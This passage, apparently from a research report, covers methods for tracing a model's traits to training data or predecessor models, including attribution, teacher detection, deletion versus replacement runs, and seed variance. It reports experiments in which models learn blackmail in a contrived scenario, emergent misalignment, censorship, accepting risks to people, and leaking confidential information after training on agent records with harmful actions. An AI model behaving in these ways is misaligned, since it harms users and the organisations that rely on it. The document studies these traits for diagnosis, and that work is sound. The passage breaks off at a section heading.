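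Related methods make different compromises. TracIn, which Bouadi and colleagues tested, compares gradients without using the Hessian. TRAK compresses each gradient with a random projection, then corrects for directions that many examples share. MAGIC, introduced in 2025, works backwards through every update of the actual training run to calculate how a small change in an item's weight would have altered the result. *Concept Influence* replaces the query with a direction that represents a behaviour, so an investigator can trace flattery in general instead of one flattering sentence. It also shows that some simple probe methods approximate this calculation and are more than 20 times as fast as gradient-based methods.

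### How well the newest estimates hold up

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested three estimators on small models whose relevant training data they knew. They removed every sentence that their filters matched to a grammatical pattern, trained a second model on the rest, and kept only the test questions that the full model got right and the second got wrong. They then counted how many of the ten highest-scoring training sentences contained the pattern. For the best estimator, the share was 86% for phrases such as "there are few cars" but only 30% for reflexives such as "himself", where a simple keyword search scored 100%. For facts, the share was at most 35%. Some apparent misses may be real influences, since "the boy hurt his knee" can help a model learn "the boy hurt himself", but someone investigating a complaint would struggle to tell these from errors.

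Attribution is harder when many training documents teach the same thing. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* describes a test in which a 4-billion-parameter model learned invented facts. With one training document per fact, the attribution method TRAK ranked the right document first about 90% of the time. With 50 documents per fact, fewer than 10% of its 50 top-ranked documents were correct. Between the same two conditions, the accuracy of another method, EK-FAC, fell from 70% to 45%. A habit that a predecessor model repeats in thousands of answers is closer to the 50-document case.

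Part of the trouble is that the usual loss multiplies each token's gradient by 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives to the correct token. A token that the model has learned perfectly therefore contributes almost nothing to the score. Removing this factor and counting only each document's highest-scoring tokens raised the share of correct documents by 35 to 72 percentage points. These gains are large, but the facts were artificial and each had a clear set of source documents.

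In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether attribution estimates match the results of retraining. They noticed that existing methods assume a simpler optimiser than AdamW, which most developers use. Correcting this for a Llama model with a billion parameters raised the correlation with retraining from 0.16–0.33 to 0.28–0.67, depending on the learning rate. A company can use the method only if it kept the training log, including the contents of each batch.

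Even MAGIC's calculation becomes unreliable over a long run. *MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026) applied it to small models learning arithmetic. Over a full run of about 30,000 steps, the numbers grew until nearly half the scores overflowed, and after a repair the scores had a correlation of only about 0.2 with the results of retraining. Over windows of 100 steps from a saved checkpoint, the correlation was 0.86 to 0.99. To get this accuracy, an investigator needs checkpoints from the part of training in which the trait appeared.

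The rankings of individual blocks of text also failed to carry over to runs with a different seed, with correlations below 0.1. Patterns for whole types of data did carry over, much as Bouadi and colleagues found with their tables. In one test, Lee and colleagues removed all the worked examples from part of the training, and the model solved none of 200 problems, compared with 148 after a random removal of the same size. This is encouraging for tracing a trait to a predecessor, because the company mostly wants to know which source mattered, rather than which sentence.

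Traits learned through reinforcement learning look even harder to trace. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) gave a 1.5-billion-parameter model a bonus for answering a made-up word with another made-up word, a planted cause much like OpenAI's goblin reward. In a closely matched earlier experiment, removing the rollouts that earned the bonus had weakened the habit by 15 to 35 percentage points, while removing random ones had no effect. The attribution estimators found training steps containing bonus-earning rollouts at more than four times the rate expected by chance, but ranking steps by gradient size, without any information about the habit, worked about as well. The estimators' scores for single rollouts changed from seed to seed, and even between fresh samples from the same model.

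This result comes from one small model, but it suggests that OpenAI was wise to compare rewards directly. The same comparison would probably have exposed Nautiyal's bonus at once. Nautiyal also had the familiar problem of incomplete records. The training logs held only hashes of the rollouts, so Nautiyal had to generate new ones to analyze individual rollouts.

Investigators who rely on attribution methods still need to retrain models to check the results. *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* found that no attribution method beat random removal for most behaviours. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever method supports their claim. Retraining also takes time and money. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), which traced how small language models learn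 grammar, it took about 5,700 GPU-hours.

### Identifying a teacher with the help of an older model

Sometimes an investigator has no training data to rank and only wants to know which teacher model a student model learned from. In *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that identifying the teacher is very difficult with the student alone but much easier with an earlier version of the student, which they call the *reference*.

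The obvious approach is to have each suspected teacher write some answers and see which ones the student finds most predictable. This fails because some teachers write text that any model finds predictable. Rawat and colleagues instead measure how much more predictable the text has become since the reference:

score = *ℓ*_R − *ℓ*_S

Here *ℓ*_R and *ℓ*_S are the average losses per token of the reference and the student on a teacher's answer. Suppose the student, Cedar, has a loss of 0.7 on Birch's answers and 0.9 on Alder's, and the reference, an earlier checkpoint of Cedar, had losses of 0.8 and 1.3. The scores are then 0.1 for Birch and 0.4 for Alder, which points to Alder as the teacher, even though Cedar's loss is lower on Birch's answers.

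In a controlled test with 19 students and four candidate teachers, the student's loss alone identified the right teacher for two students, and the reference-based score did so for all 19. The score worked even when the test questions differed from the training questions, and for a student that had trained on only 32 of the teacher's answers. It also picked DeepSeek R1 out of ten candidates for all seven of R1's publicly released students. When the researchers used only R1's final answers, without its reasoning, the method identified R1 for none of them. Many companies hide their models' reasoning, so outsiders often couldn't use this method, but a developer investigating its own earlier models could.

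The method is less reliable at deciding whether any of the candidates was the teacher. With a threshold set on other teachers' students, its accuracy was 61%, compared with 50% for guessing. The experiments also cover only students that had one teacher and were trained on its text in a final round of SFT. In real pipelines, one model often writes the data and another rewords it, and Rawat and colleagues don't know which of the two the method would identify.

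The choice of reference model can determine whether the teacher is identified. For a Llama student taught by the open model GPT-OSS-120B, comparison with an earlier instruction-tuned Llama identified the teacher every time, but comparison with the student's base model, from before instruction tuning, never did. When Rawat and colleagues examined GPT-OSS itself, they had no suitable earlier version, so they used GPT-2 XL, a much older OpenAI model, which left their conclusion highly uncertain.

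A company that plans to wait until a problem appears should keep the checkpoint from just before each stage that uses a predecessor's output, in a form that still gives token probabilities. The previous release may be a poor substitute if it learned from the same predecessor, because its loss on that predecessor's text will already be low. The company should also keep samples of each predecessor's answers, including the reasoning, in case it later loses access to the model. At two bytes per weight, a checkpoint of a 70-billion-parameter model takes 140 gigabytes, so storing one costs far less than training a control model.

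## Does removing data show what the data caused?

To test whether a set of training examples caused a trait, investigators usually delete the examples and retrain the model. If the trait disappears, the examples were necessary for it. If it remains, investigators may conclude that the examples did not contribute to it. Attribution methods and data filters are also based on the assumption that removing a trait's cause removes the trait.

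Data may have helped cause a trait even if the trait remains after the data is removed, because a model may have several ways of learning the same trait. In June 2026, Google DeepMind reported that deleting certain prompts and their answers left two of Gemini's traits almost unchanged, while keeping the prompts and replacing the answers with another model's removed both traits. Two investigators could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same data if one only deleted it and the other only replaced the answers.

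### When any one of several causes is enough

Suppose Cedar ends 20 of every 100 answers with a proverb, compared with 2 for its base model. Cedar learned the habit from three batches of Alder's answers, any one of which is enough to teach it in full.

| Batches in the training data | Answers ending with a proverb |
|---|---|
| All three | 20 in 100 |
| Any two | 20 in 100 |
| Any one | 20 in 100 |
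| None | 2 in 100 |

If the company deletes the batches one at a time, it measures a removal effect of zero for each and wrongly concludes that none of them had an effect. If it instead adds each batch alone to data that contains none of them, each raises the rate by 18 points, and the effects add up to 54 points, three times the true effect. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) warns of this double counting when people add up the influence scores of near-duplicate examples.

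One remedy is to average each batch's effect over every order in which the company could add the batches. Whichever batch comes first raises the rate by 18 points, and the other two add nothing. Each batch comes first in a third of the orders, so each gets a score of 6, and the scores add up to the true 18. This average is the *Shapley value* from game theory. *When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?* (2026) proves that the same pattern holds for any group of interchangeable examples, where deleting one at a time always gives each a value of zero and the Shapley value divides the credit equally. But an exact calculation needs a training run for every combination of batches, or eight runs for three batches and more than a million for 20.

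If a model's habit depended on two batches of training data together, deleting either batch would remove the habit, but adding only one would not produce it. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) draws the same contrast for the parts of a neural network. Knocking parts out identifies those that are all required, while restoring them identifies those that can substitute for each other.

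The company could still have found the source of the proverbs by deleting all three batches together. With real data, it would first have to recognise every example that teaches the habit, including any in which the habit is too faint to notice.

### Google DeepMind's teacher swaps

Google DeepMind studied three traits that Gemini shows after SFT:

- *Negative emotion.* The researchers told the model again and again that it was wrong, and an automatic rater scored the emotion in its replies from 0 to 10.
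- *Date confusion.* They gave it 800 requests to summarise documents dated 2026, and counted how often its reasoning or its answer doubted that it was really 2026.
- *Blackmail.* They used a contrived scenario in which an AI agent that handles a company's email could use an executive's affair as leverage.

They then took 10,000 random prompts from the SFT data of Olmo 3 and made four training sets with the same prompts but different answers. One set kept the original answers, written by QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. The answers in the other three came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1, one model per set. The researchers trained the same student, a version of Gemini 3 Flash that had only been pretrained, separately on each set.

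The student showed date confusion and blackmail after training on Gemini's answers but not after training on Olmo's. Both runs used the same base model and prompts, so the answers caused the difference. This also shows that pretraining had not permanently fixed these two traits. The Kimi and GLM runs make it less likely that Olmo's answers are a special case, because the student's scores broadly followed the teacher's across the single-teacher runs.

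Negative emotion, by contrast, hardly depended on which model had answered the prompts, but it was lower with Olmo's prompts than with the ones Gemini normally trains on. Gemini's usual prompts may include some that draw frustrated answers, or they may leave open how a model should react to criticism, so that it falls back on what it learned in pretraining. The researchers tested neither explanation. Pretraining seems to play some part, since Olmo's own base model scored much lower than Gemini's after training on the same Olmo data. An investigator who changed only which model wrote the answers would have missed the main cause of this trait.

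The researchers next made mixed datasets by choosing at random between Gemini's and Olmo's answer to each prompt. Date confusion rose roughly in proportion to the share of Gemini answers. Blackmail was noisier and rose faster, so a fairly small share of Gemini answers was enough to raise it.

Finally, the researchers deliberately chose the 734 of 10,000 prompts for which Gemini's or Olmo's answer mentioned a date. They trained the student four times, varying how they treated these prompts and which model answered the other 9,266.

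| The 734 date prompts | The other 9,266 prompts | Date confusion |
|---|---|---|
| Answered by Gemini | Answered by Olmo's teachers | Present |
| Deleted | Answered by Olmo's teachers | Largely absent |
| Answered by Olmo's teachers | Answered by Gemini | Largely absent |
| Deleted | Answered by Gemini | Present |

The blackmail results followed the same pattern, with 540 prompts where either model's answer involved roleplay. In both cases, 5 to 7% of the prompts determined whether the student had the trait when those prompts were in the data, but deleting them had almost no effect.

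The date result is specific to date prompts. Going by the random mixtures, replacing 734 of Gemini's answers at random should have removed only about 7% of the date confusion. None of the other prompt groups the researchers tried had a larger effect than expected for its size.

Blackmail was less specific, as almost every change affected it. Gemini's answers to 89 prompts from a safety dataset that either model refused were enough to raise the student's rate of blackmail. Google DeepMind suggests that Gemini blackmails because it tends to roleplay, and that the student picks up this tendency. That is plausible, but unless those 89 prompts also involved roleplay, something else must also raise the rate.

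### What the replacement proves

A replacement run both removes one teacher's answers and adds another's. The last two rows of the table separate these changes. Both runs contain the same Gemini answers to the 9,266 prompts without dates. The only difference is that one run also contains Olmo's answers to the 734 date prompts. The date confusion went away only in that run, so Olmo's answers must have suppressed it.

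Redundant causes alone can't explain this. In the deletion run, Gemini's other answers were enough to cause date confusion. If Olmo's answers had been neutral, the trait would have survived the replacement too.

Gemini's answers to the date prompts produced date confusion even when Olmo's teachers had answered everything else. Google DeepMind calls these prompts necessary for the trait as well as sufficient, but "necessary" is too strong, because the trait also appeared without any date prompts. A more exact reading is that the student learns how to treat dates from examples that mention them, and relies on the rest of its training when there are none.

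This matters less to a developer who only wants to get rid of the trait, because replacement worked, but it could mislead someone looking for the source. In the original Cedar example, Cedar kept apologising after the company replaced Alder's answers with another model's. If the apologies had stopped, the company might have blamed Alder's answers, when the new answers had suppressed a habit that Cedar was learning from Birch's.

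To tell these possibilities apart, the company needs to do a deletion run as well as the replacement run. If the apologies stop in both, Alder's answers were necessary. If they stop only after the replacement, the new answers are suppressing a habit that the rest of the data can still teach. A second replacement with another teacher would show whether the suppression depends on which model wrote the new answers. The company could also train on both models' answers to every disputed prompt to see which model's answers have more influence.

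Deleting data also changes which prompts the model trains on. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) describes a filter that removed between 39 and 84% of what three biased teachers had written but almost nothing from unbiased ones. Of 60 prompts, between 22 and 52 remained for the biased teachers, compared with all 60 for the others. The list of remaining prompts could carry information about the trait even if every remaining answer was harmless. This can't fully explain how the trait passed on, since it also passed on in larger models for which the filter kept most of the data. A replacement run keeps every prompt, so it avoids this side effect.

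### Why the trait survives deletion

Google DeepMind doesn't know which of Gemini's other answers carry the traits, but its researchers give two main explanations for how a trait could survive filtering. The filter may have missed milder versions of the trait, and training on these could lead the student model to show the full trait in a test. Or the student may treat its training data as evidence about what kind of assistant it is supposed to be. If answers on many subjects all sound like Gemini, the student may take on the rest of Gemini's character too, including its doubts about the date. However, the three traits responded differently to the same changes, so a single quality of "Gemini-ness" is unlikely to explain all of them.

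The researchers consider subliminal learning an unlikely explanation because the teacher, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the student, Gemini 3 Flash, started from different weights, and because the students didn't simply copy their teachers. The students showed less date confusion than the teachers but more blackmail.

The first reason is weaker now that Tang, Anand and Paulo have found that a preference can sometimes pass between models with different starting weights. The swaps don't settle the question either. Subliminal learning can work through any kind of text, so it would explain why the trait survived the deletion. Explicit examples of accepting the date could then override a tendency the student had picked up this way. The best evidence against this explanation is that similar results have since appeared with teachers and students from different companies, where subliminal learning is usually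 weak.

The researchers say they would like to try using other teachers' answers to Gemini's own SFT prompts, which would be closer to how Google trains Gemini. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) list the June experiments among their team's work on Gemini's later training but don't mention such a test.

### The same comparison with open models

In July 2026, an independent researcher repeated the comparison with models that anyone can download, using 20,000 prompts from Olmo 3's SFT data. The teacher for the blackmail test was Gemma 4 31B, a Google model that blackmails in almost every run of the scenario. The student was Nemotron 3 Super, a much larger NVIDIA model that had already been trained for conversation.

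Nemotron blackmailed in 4.7% of runs before training on Gemma's answers and in 26% afterwards (21 to 31% across three training seeds). Deleting the 844 prompts that seemed to involve roleplay left the rate at 26%. Replacing Gemma's answers to those prompts with answers from a small Qwen model, which itself blackmails 2% of the time, lowered the rate to 8.7%. By the reasoning above, the drop of about 17 points came from adding Qwen's answers, not from removing Gemma's. Training with Qwen's answers to 844 random prompts instead would show whether the drop depends on using the roleplay prompts.

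Two smaller student models didn't learn to blackmail. After training on Gemma's answers, a 9-billion-parameter Qwen base model blackmailed in at most 1% of runs and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model in about 3%, roughly as often as untrained models. The Llama student often couldn't follow the scenario coherently, so its low rate doesn't show much about what Gemma's answers can teach. The Qwen student could follow it, and it's unclear why it didn't pick up the trait. Google DeepMind has a similar problem with Olmo, which probably doesn't blackmail because it isn't capable enough. Low rates in a small control model are therefore weak evidence that the data is harmless.

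The small Qwen model did pick up negative emotion from the older Gemma 3 27B. A filter removed 1,011 answers with any trace of negative emotion, but the student still averaged 0.68 out of 10 for negative emotion. A stricter filter removed almost twice as many answers and lowered the score only to 0.63, a difference well within the variation between seeds. Both scores are low, and most of the emotional replies were mild. But the scores were higher than those of a control student that learned from Llama 3.1 70B on the same kinds of prompts, so imitating just any teacher doesn't explain them.

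Here the choice of teacher affected the student's negative emotion, unlike in Google DeepMind's experiments. The two results may be compatible, because Gemma 3 is an unusually negative teacher and the students had different base models. The researcher also tested a simple version of the character explanation by deleting every answer that mentioned Gemma, Google or related names. The student stopped identifying itself as Gemma but stayed just as negative.

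The third trait was censorship. The teacher, Qwen3.5-9B, denied about 44% of the documented facts in a set of questions on subjects sensitive in China, such as the Tiananmen protests. A Llama base model denied about 1% before training on Qwen's answers and about 35% afterward, even though a filter had removed every answer it flagged as sensitive. The filter flagged only four of the 20,000 answers, so almost all of the effect came from answers about other subjects.

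The researcher then added 660 new prompts about China to the training data. The student denied 48% of the facts when Qwen answered these prompts, and about 5% when the more honest Gemma 3 answered them. The Gemma run still included all of Qwen's other answers, so the censorship mostly went away without anyone removing its source. This is the clearest demonstration that new answers can suppress a trait. An investigator who looked only at whether a repair worked could badly misjudge the trait's source.

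Censorship may not always transfer so easily. According to Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone new research shows*, the company CTGT trained a model on the outputs of DeepSeek V4 Flash, and its findings are evidence against the worry that Chinese open models spread Chinese political ideas. The two studies used different teacher models, so both results could be right.

### Replacing only the trait

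The best substitute for a suspected teacher is the same model without the trait. Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, came close to this by training two variants of the open model Qwen3-32B, one more willing to accept a risk to people in order to reach its goal and one less willing. These two and the unmodified model answered the same science and technology questions. Tang and Yen kept only the questions that every variant answered correctly, and used the answers to train students with other base models.

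*Harm avoidance* here means the share of test scenarios in which a model gives up some progress towards its goal in order to protect people. A small Qwen student of the harm-accepting teacher avoided harm in 31% of scenarios, compared with 46% for a student of the unmodified teacher and 59% for a student of the harm-avoiding one. The training questions were unrelated to safety, so the replacement answers did not directly teach anything about harm. Because of this, and because the teachers were closely matched, the result is much better evidence about the source of the trait than a swap between unrelated models would be.

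Tang and Yen also replaced the harm-accepting teacher's answers with the unmodified teacher's in stages. Replacing a quarter of them raised the Qwen student's harm avoidance from 31% to 39%, and replacing half raised it to 47%, about the same as replacing all of them. A student based on IBM's Granite needed three quarters replaced to get that far. Both students changed gradually, as Gemini Flash did with random mixtures of answers about dates. Transfer was weaker when the teachers were variants of a Mistral model, and one student then showed almost no difference between teachers.

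Rewording by another model is a poor way to clean the data, because the rewriter adds its own influence. In one test, Tang and Yen had two models, Granite and Ministral, paraphrase the unmodified teacher's answers and trained a Ministral student on each version. Compared with its level before training, the student's harm avoidance rose by 18 points with Granite's wording and fell by 2 with Ministral's. The gap between students of the harm-accepting and harm-avoiding teachers remained after every rewording.

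Deleting a very small part of each answer worked better. At about 2% of positions in the text, one of the two teachers would have chosen a different next word. When Tang and Yen excluded those positions from training, the gap in harm avoidance shrank from 28 to 20 points in the Qwen students and from 23 to 10 in the Granite students. Excluding the same number of random positions had little effect. Deleting data can therefore reveal part of a cause even when a reader can't see the trait in the text, but finding these positions required comparing the teacher with a second version of it.

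A developer can also keep the same teacher model and change its instructions. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (Dixit, 2026) used Gemini 2.5 Flash to write about 1,000 records of an AI agent at work, some with harmful actions such as shutting down another agent's process. After training on them, a Llama model leaked confidential information in 24.9% of test runs, up from 4.6% before. Training on the same records with the harmful steps deleted gave a rate of 24.6%. The rate was 15.5% when the model was trained on new records that Gemini wrote to be harmless from the start.

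This comparison involves only one teacher, so the request for harmful behaviour seems to have affected the rest of each record too. However, Dixit used only one prompt for each main test, and the new records may differ from the old ones in other ways. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote harmless records for the same tasks, the rate was 11.0%, which suggests that the choice of generator also matters.

### When deletion works

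Deletion is informative when the examples that cause a trait are concentrated and easy to find. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, studied emergent misalignment, in which training on narrowly harmful examples makes a model misbehave more broadly. They scored the examples by estimated influence or by harmfulness, removed some by score, and retrained. Misalignment rose or fell substantially depending on which examples they removed. The influence scores worked best when they came from the model being retrained.

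Attribution rarely beat random deletion in Olmo 3, but the researchers who found this had a similar success in a simpler test. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations, and the resulting model gave misaligned answers 18.7% of the time. A language model then picked out the 6,000 most suspicious examples, and 97% of them were bad advice. Deleting them reduced the rate of misaligned answers to zero, while deleting 6,000 examples at random reduced it only to 13.9%.

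Olmo's broad habits, such as presenting both sides of an argument, also appeared when the researchers trained only on coding problems. This suggests that almost any part of the SFT data was enough to produce them, which would explain why deletion rarely worked. Refusal was the main exception. Deleting the examples that seemed most responsible for refusal reduced it, and adding such examples to the coding data brought it back. Testing in both directions gives stronger evidence than deletion alone, because it also shows that the examples can produce the trait.

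### Why the comparison needs records

Swapping teachers requires a record of which model answered each prompt. Suppose Cedar doubts the date, and its training data contains 700 answers that mention one, some by Alder and some by Birch. The company can find all 700 by searching the text, but without the record it can only replace all of them, and if the doubts disappear, it won't know whose answers mattered. The record lets it replace Alder's and Birch's answers separately.

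Dixit's results are another reason to keep the generator's instructions in the record, because the instructions can affect the successor even after a filter has removed every harmful step.

The replacement answers also need a record of which model wrote each one. In the Google DeepMind experiments, "Olmo's answers" came from two models, and the swap shows only that their answers together suppressed date confusion. Testing whether one model's answers were responsible would require a label on each answer and at least one more training run.

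## Can a cheaper control run stand in for the full one?

Finding a trait's source can take several control runs, and few companies can afford that many full training runs. They can save money by using a smaller model, training each version only once, or using whichever substitute teacher model is available, but any of these can make the comparison misleading.

If the company compared a small Cedar trained without Alder's data to the full-sized Cedar, it couldn't separate the effect of the data from the effect of size. It has to train two small models, one with Alder's data and one without, and assume that the difference between them predicts the difference between two large ones.

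### Predicting large models from small ones

For general ability, a smaller control run can usually stand in for the full one. Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, trained language models of several sizes on ten different training sets and measured their losses on six tests. The losses of models with 57 million parameters closely tracked those of models with 760 million, although the small models used 175 times less compute. This held even on some tests where the small models' answers were no better than guesses, because the loss can fall when the right answer becomes slightly more probable, before the model starts choosing it. Models with 40 million parameters predicted the larger models' losses poorly on two of the six tests.

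Some of those training sets came from entirely different sources, such as Wikipedia, so their effects were probably easier to see than the effect of leaving out one predecessor. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) made finer comparisons among 25 sets of pretraining data, some of which differed only in a filter or one missing source. Results from models with 150 million parameters correctly predicted which of two sets would produce the better billion-parameter model about 80% of the time. Extrapolating from several model sizes was no more accurate.

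How well a small run predicts a large one depends heavily on what is measured. On five benchmarks, Magnusson and colleagues got more than 80% of predictions right with 0.01% of the large model's compute by measuring the probability of answers instead of counting correct ones. A company could test for a trait such as apologising in the same way, by measuring how likely a small Cedar is to begin a reply with "Sorry" instead of counting its apologies. The prompts should bring out the trait, because *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) warns that a small model's loss on generic text is a poor guide to later performance. *Signal and Noise* (2025), which covers 465 models, found that small-scale rankings are more likely to hold on tests where the differences between models are large compared with the noise. Averaging a model's scores over several checkpoints also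 improved the predictions.

Using identical settings for both versions seems fair but can decide the result. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, found that a small model did better on one web dataset than on a more strictly deduplicated version of it, but a slightly higher learning rate reversed the order. They explain this with a single training step. If *η* is the learning rate, *g* the gradient on the training data, *v* the gradient on the test data and *H* the Hessian of the test loss, the step changes the test loss by about

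−*η* *v*ᵀ*g* + ½*η*² *g*ᵀ*Hg*

The first term measures how well the gradient on the training data agrees with the gradient on the test data. The second depends on curvature, and at ordinary learning rates it can be large enough to reverse the ranking of two datasets. With a tiny learning rate, the first term dominates. Rankings of 23 datasets from a 125-million-parameter model trained this way correlated above 0.95 with rankings from carefully tuned billion-parameter models.

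Some rankings reverse as models grow. Wang and Kanamori (2026), in *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining*, varied how many times a model repeated a limited set of mathematical text. A 50-million-parameter model did better with 16 passes than with eight, but an 80-million-parameter model did better with eight. At 520 million parameters, eight passes did better in all 12 pairs of runs. Results from the 50-million-parameter model alone could not have predicted this. But when Wang and Kanamori used the trend across three small sizes to pick three of seven candidate repetition counts for two other datasets, their picks included the best one at both 200 million and 520 million parameters. A company could likewise train both versions of its model at two or three sizes to see whether the gap between them is growing, shrinking or about to reverse.

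### Traits that small models don't show

All of this evidence concerns loss and benchmark scores. Khaddaj and colleagues mention that a developer might want to predict toxicity, but they didn't test this. There is less evidence on traits, and it is less encouraging.

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, studied emergent misalignment in 12 open models, the largest with 671 billion parameters. Using two seeds, they fine-tuned each model on insecure code and a control on secure code, to subtract the effect of learning to code. Only two models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, became significantly more misaligned than their controls with both seeds. The smallest models showed almost no difference. A company that ran this comparison only on an 8-billion-parameter model could have concluded that the insecure code was harmless.

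When Schreiber and Goldstein used reckless medical advice instead of code, all 12 models became more misaligned, though the larger ones changed more. So a small pair can reveal an effect, but if it shows none, that is only weak evidence that none exists, as with the smaller students that did not learn to blackmail from Gemma.

Training small models at a tiny learning rate makes them better at ranking datasets, but it could also make them less likely to show the trait. In the insecure-code experiments, misalignment usually appeared only after the model had nearly mastered the task. Training GPT-4o at 3% of the default learning rate reduced its misalignment by about three quarters and kept almost all of its coding performance. A pair of small models trained at a very low rate might therefore both lack the trait, even though the large model will have it.

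A small pair can also correctly predict a trait's overall rate without predicting where the trait will appear. *Evidence-Type Competition* (2026) tested how well models learned the direction of cause and effect in artificial worlds. One kind of training data made models reverse the effect more often than control data did, both at 25 million parameters and at a billion. But the large model reversed only six of 17 worlds that the small one reversed, about as many as expected by chance. If a small Cedar refuses more harmless requests because of Birch's answers, the full-sized Cedar may do so too, but it may refuse different requests.

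### How much runs differ by chance

If *σ* is the standard deviation of a trait's rate between seeds and the company trains *n* models of each version, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of

*σ*√(2/*n*)

With a spread of 4 percentage points and three runs of each version, the standard error of the difference is 4 × √(2/3), or about 3.3 points. To pass the usual 5% significance test, the measured difference would have to be at least 6.4 points if the company already knew the spread, and about 9 points if it had to estimate the spread from the same six runs. If Alder's data really raised the rate by 3 points, the company would most likely miss it.

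Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, give a formula for the number of runs needed to have a 90% chance of detecting a true difference *Δ*:

*n* ≥ 2((1.96 + 1.28)*σ*/*Δ*)²

With a spread of 4 points, detecting a 10-point effect takes four runs of each version, a 5-point effect 14 and a 3-point effect 38. Halving the effect quadruples the number of runs. The formula assumes that the spread is known, so it somewhat underestimates the runs needed when that number is very small.

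One team was fine-tuning models to reason in Greek. When accuracy didn't improve, they spent several weeks treating this as a data problem and built five more training sets. They then retrained one configuration with three seeds, and the resulting models scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. The 7.7-point gap was larger than every effect of data or training recipe they had been trying to explain. More test questions would not have solved this, because they reduce only the error in measuring each model, not the variation between seeds. Detecting the team's largest effect would have taken about 11 runs of each version, which was more than they had the resources for.

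The spread across the same three runs also depends on the trait. The models failed to put their answer in the requested format 10%, 41% and 3% of the time, but all three almost always reasoned in Greek. A single run of each version would have been enough to detect the change of language, since the original models never reasoned in Greek.

Other projects have found that traits vary widely between runs. In *ufakzeka-1* (2026), which describes a small Turkish model, three runs on identical data failed 3, 9 and 18 of 50 trials in a test of the model's identity. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) reports that training a model to change its response style raised its rate of stereotyped answers by 1.24, 0.57 and 0.66 percentage points with three seeds. The rate rose with every seed, but someone who had only the first run would have estimated an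 effect about twice as large as the other two showed.

A company can't simply assume that its model varies from run to run as much as someone else's does. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) calculated that detecting gaps in how well speech models serve different groups of people would take anywhere from one to 94 runs. Those figures are based on six runs, so they are accurate only to within about a factor of ten. *PolyPythias* (2025) provides ten pretraining runs at each of five model sizes, so researchers can at least measure how much a given trait varies between runs of small models.

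A few runs are enough to detect an effect that is large compared with the spread between runs. *ReScraper* (2026) compared two ways of cleaning web text, with five runs of each. The average benchmark scores were 0.154 and 0.142, with a spread of about 0.004, and every run with the better method scored higher than every run with the other.

Using the same seeds for both versions, as in the removal effect defined earlier, can also reduce the standard error. If a seed that produces a high rate in one version tends to do so in the other, some of the random variation cancels out. With a correlation *ρ* between the paired rates, the standard error becomes *σ*√(2(1 − *ρ*)/*n*). In the example with three runs, a correlation of 0.75 would halve it to about 1.6 points. The correlation may be much lower in practice, because removing data changes which examples the model trains on at each step, even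 with the same seed. Two branches from one checkpoint share all the random variation from before they split, but the effect might be specific to that checkpoint, so it is safer to branch from several.

### Substitutes that share an ancestor

Suppose the company suspects that Cedar learned from Alder to open answers by praising the question, and it replaces Alder's answers in Cedar's training data with those of another model, Elm. If Elm's developers trained it on Alder's output, Elm may praise questions too. Cedar would then keep the habit, and the company would wrongly conclude that Alder wasn't the source.

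Such connections are hard to rule out, as ModSleuth's long dependency chains showed. Choosing models from different companies doesn't guarantee independence either. Kirouane and Petrocheilos fine-tuned models from Alibaba, OpenAI and NVIDIA, but two models from a single commercial family had written much of the reasoning in the training data. If an odd habit appeared across all three companies' fine-tuned models, it would look like a general effect of learning to reason in Greek, but it might come from the two models that wrote the reasoning.

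Both versions of Cedar will normally start from the same pretraining data, and if that includes web pages written by Alder, the control isn't free of Alder's influence. Suppose Cedar praises the question in 20 of every 100 answers, a model with no connection to Alder does so in 2, and removing Alder's SFT answers lowers Cedar's rate to 14. Those answers added 6 points to what the rest of training produced. The other 12 points of the 18-point gap between the two models could come from Alder's text on the web, from a model that learned from Alder, or from something unrelated.

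Shared ancestry usually makes the two versions more alike, so it is more likely to hide an effect than to create one. A control that removes only one route can therefore show that the route mattered, but finding no difference doesn't rule the route out.

To remove the web route, a developer could pretrain the control on text from before chatbots. One of the datasets in *DataDecide*, C4, comes from a web crawl of April 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT. Magnusson and colleagues released models with up to a billion parameters trained on it. C4's makers filtered the text with simple rules, so no recent model could influence the result by choosing what to keep. But old text differs from new text in subjects and style. A model trained on nothing later than 2019 would be a useless control for date confusion, because the age of its training data could itself make it doubt that the year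 is 2026. It would be a better control for a verbal habit that people rarely had before chatbots.

The problem grows with each generation. If every new model trains on the output of all the earlier ones, Alder's influence reaches its first successor by one route, its second by two (directly and through the first), its third by four and its fourth by eight. A control that withholds Alder's own text from the fourth successor blocks only the direct route and leaves the other seven open. To block them all, the company would also have to retrain the first three successors without Alder's text and use their output to train the control. The indirect routes can matter, since the owl preference that Vo and colleagues studied weakened but survived ten generations of training on nothing but numbers.

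Keeping an old model and an old pretrained checkpoint from before Alder existed is much cheaper. An old model can't have learned from a newer one, so its answers can serve as replacements free of Alder's influence, and the checkpoint can serve as a starting point that is also free of it. But the old model will probably write worse answers, so the company would need to check that the trait didn't disappear just because Cedar had become less capable.

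### Comparing without retraining

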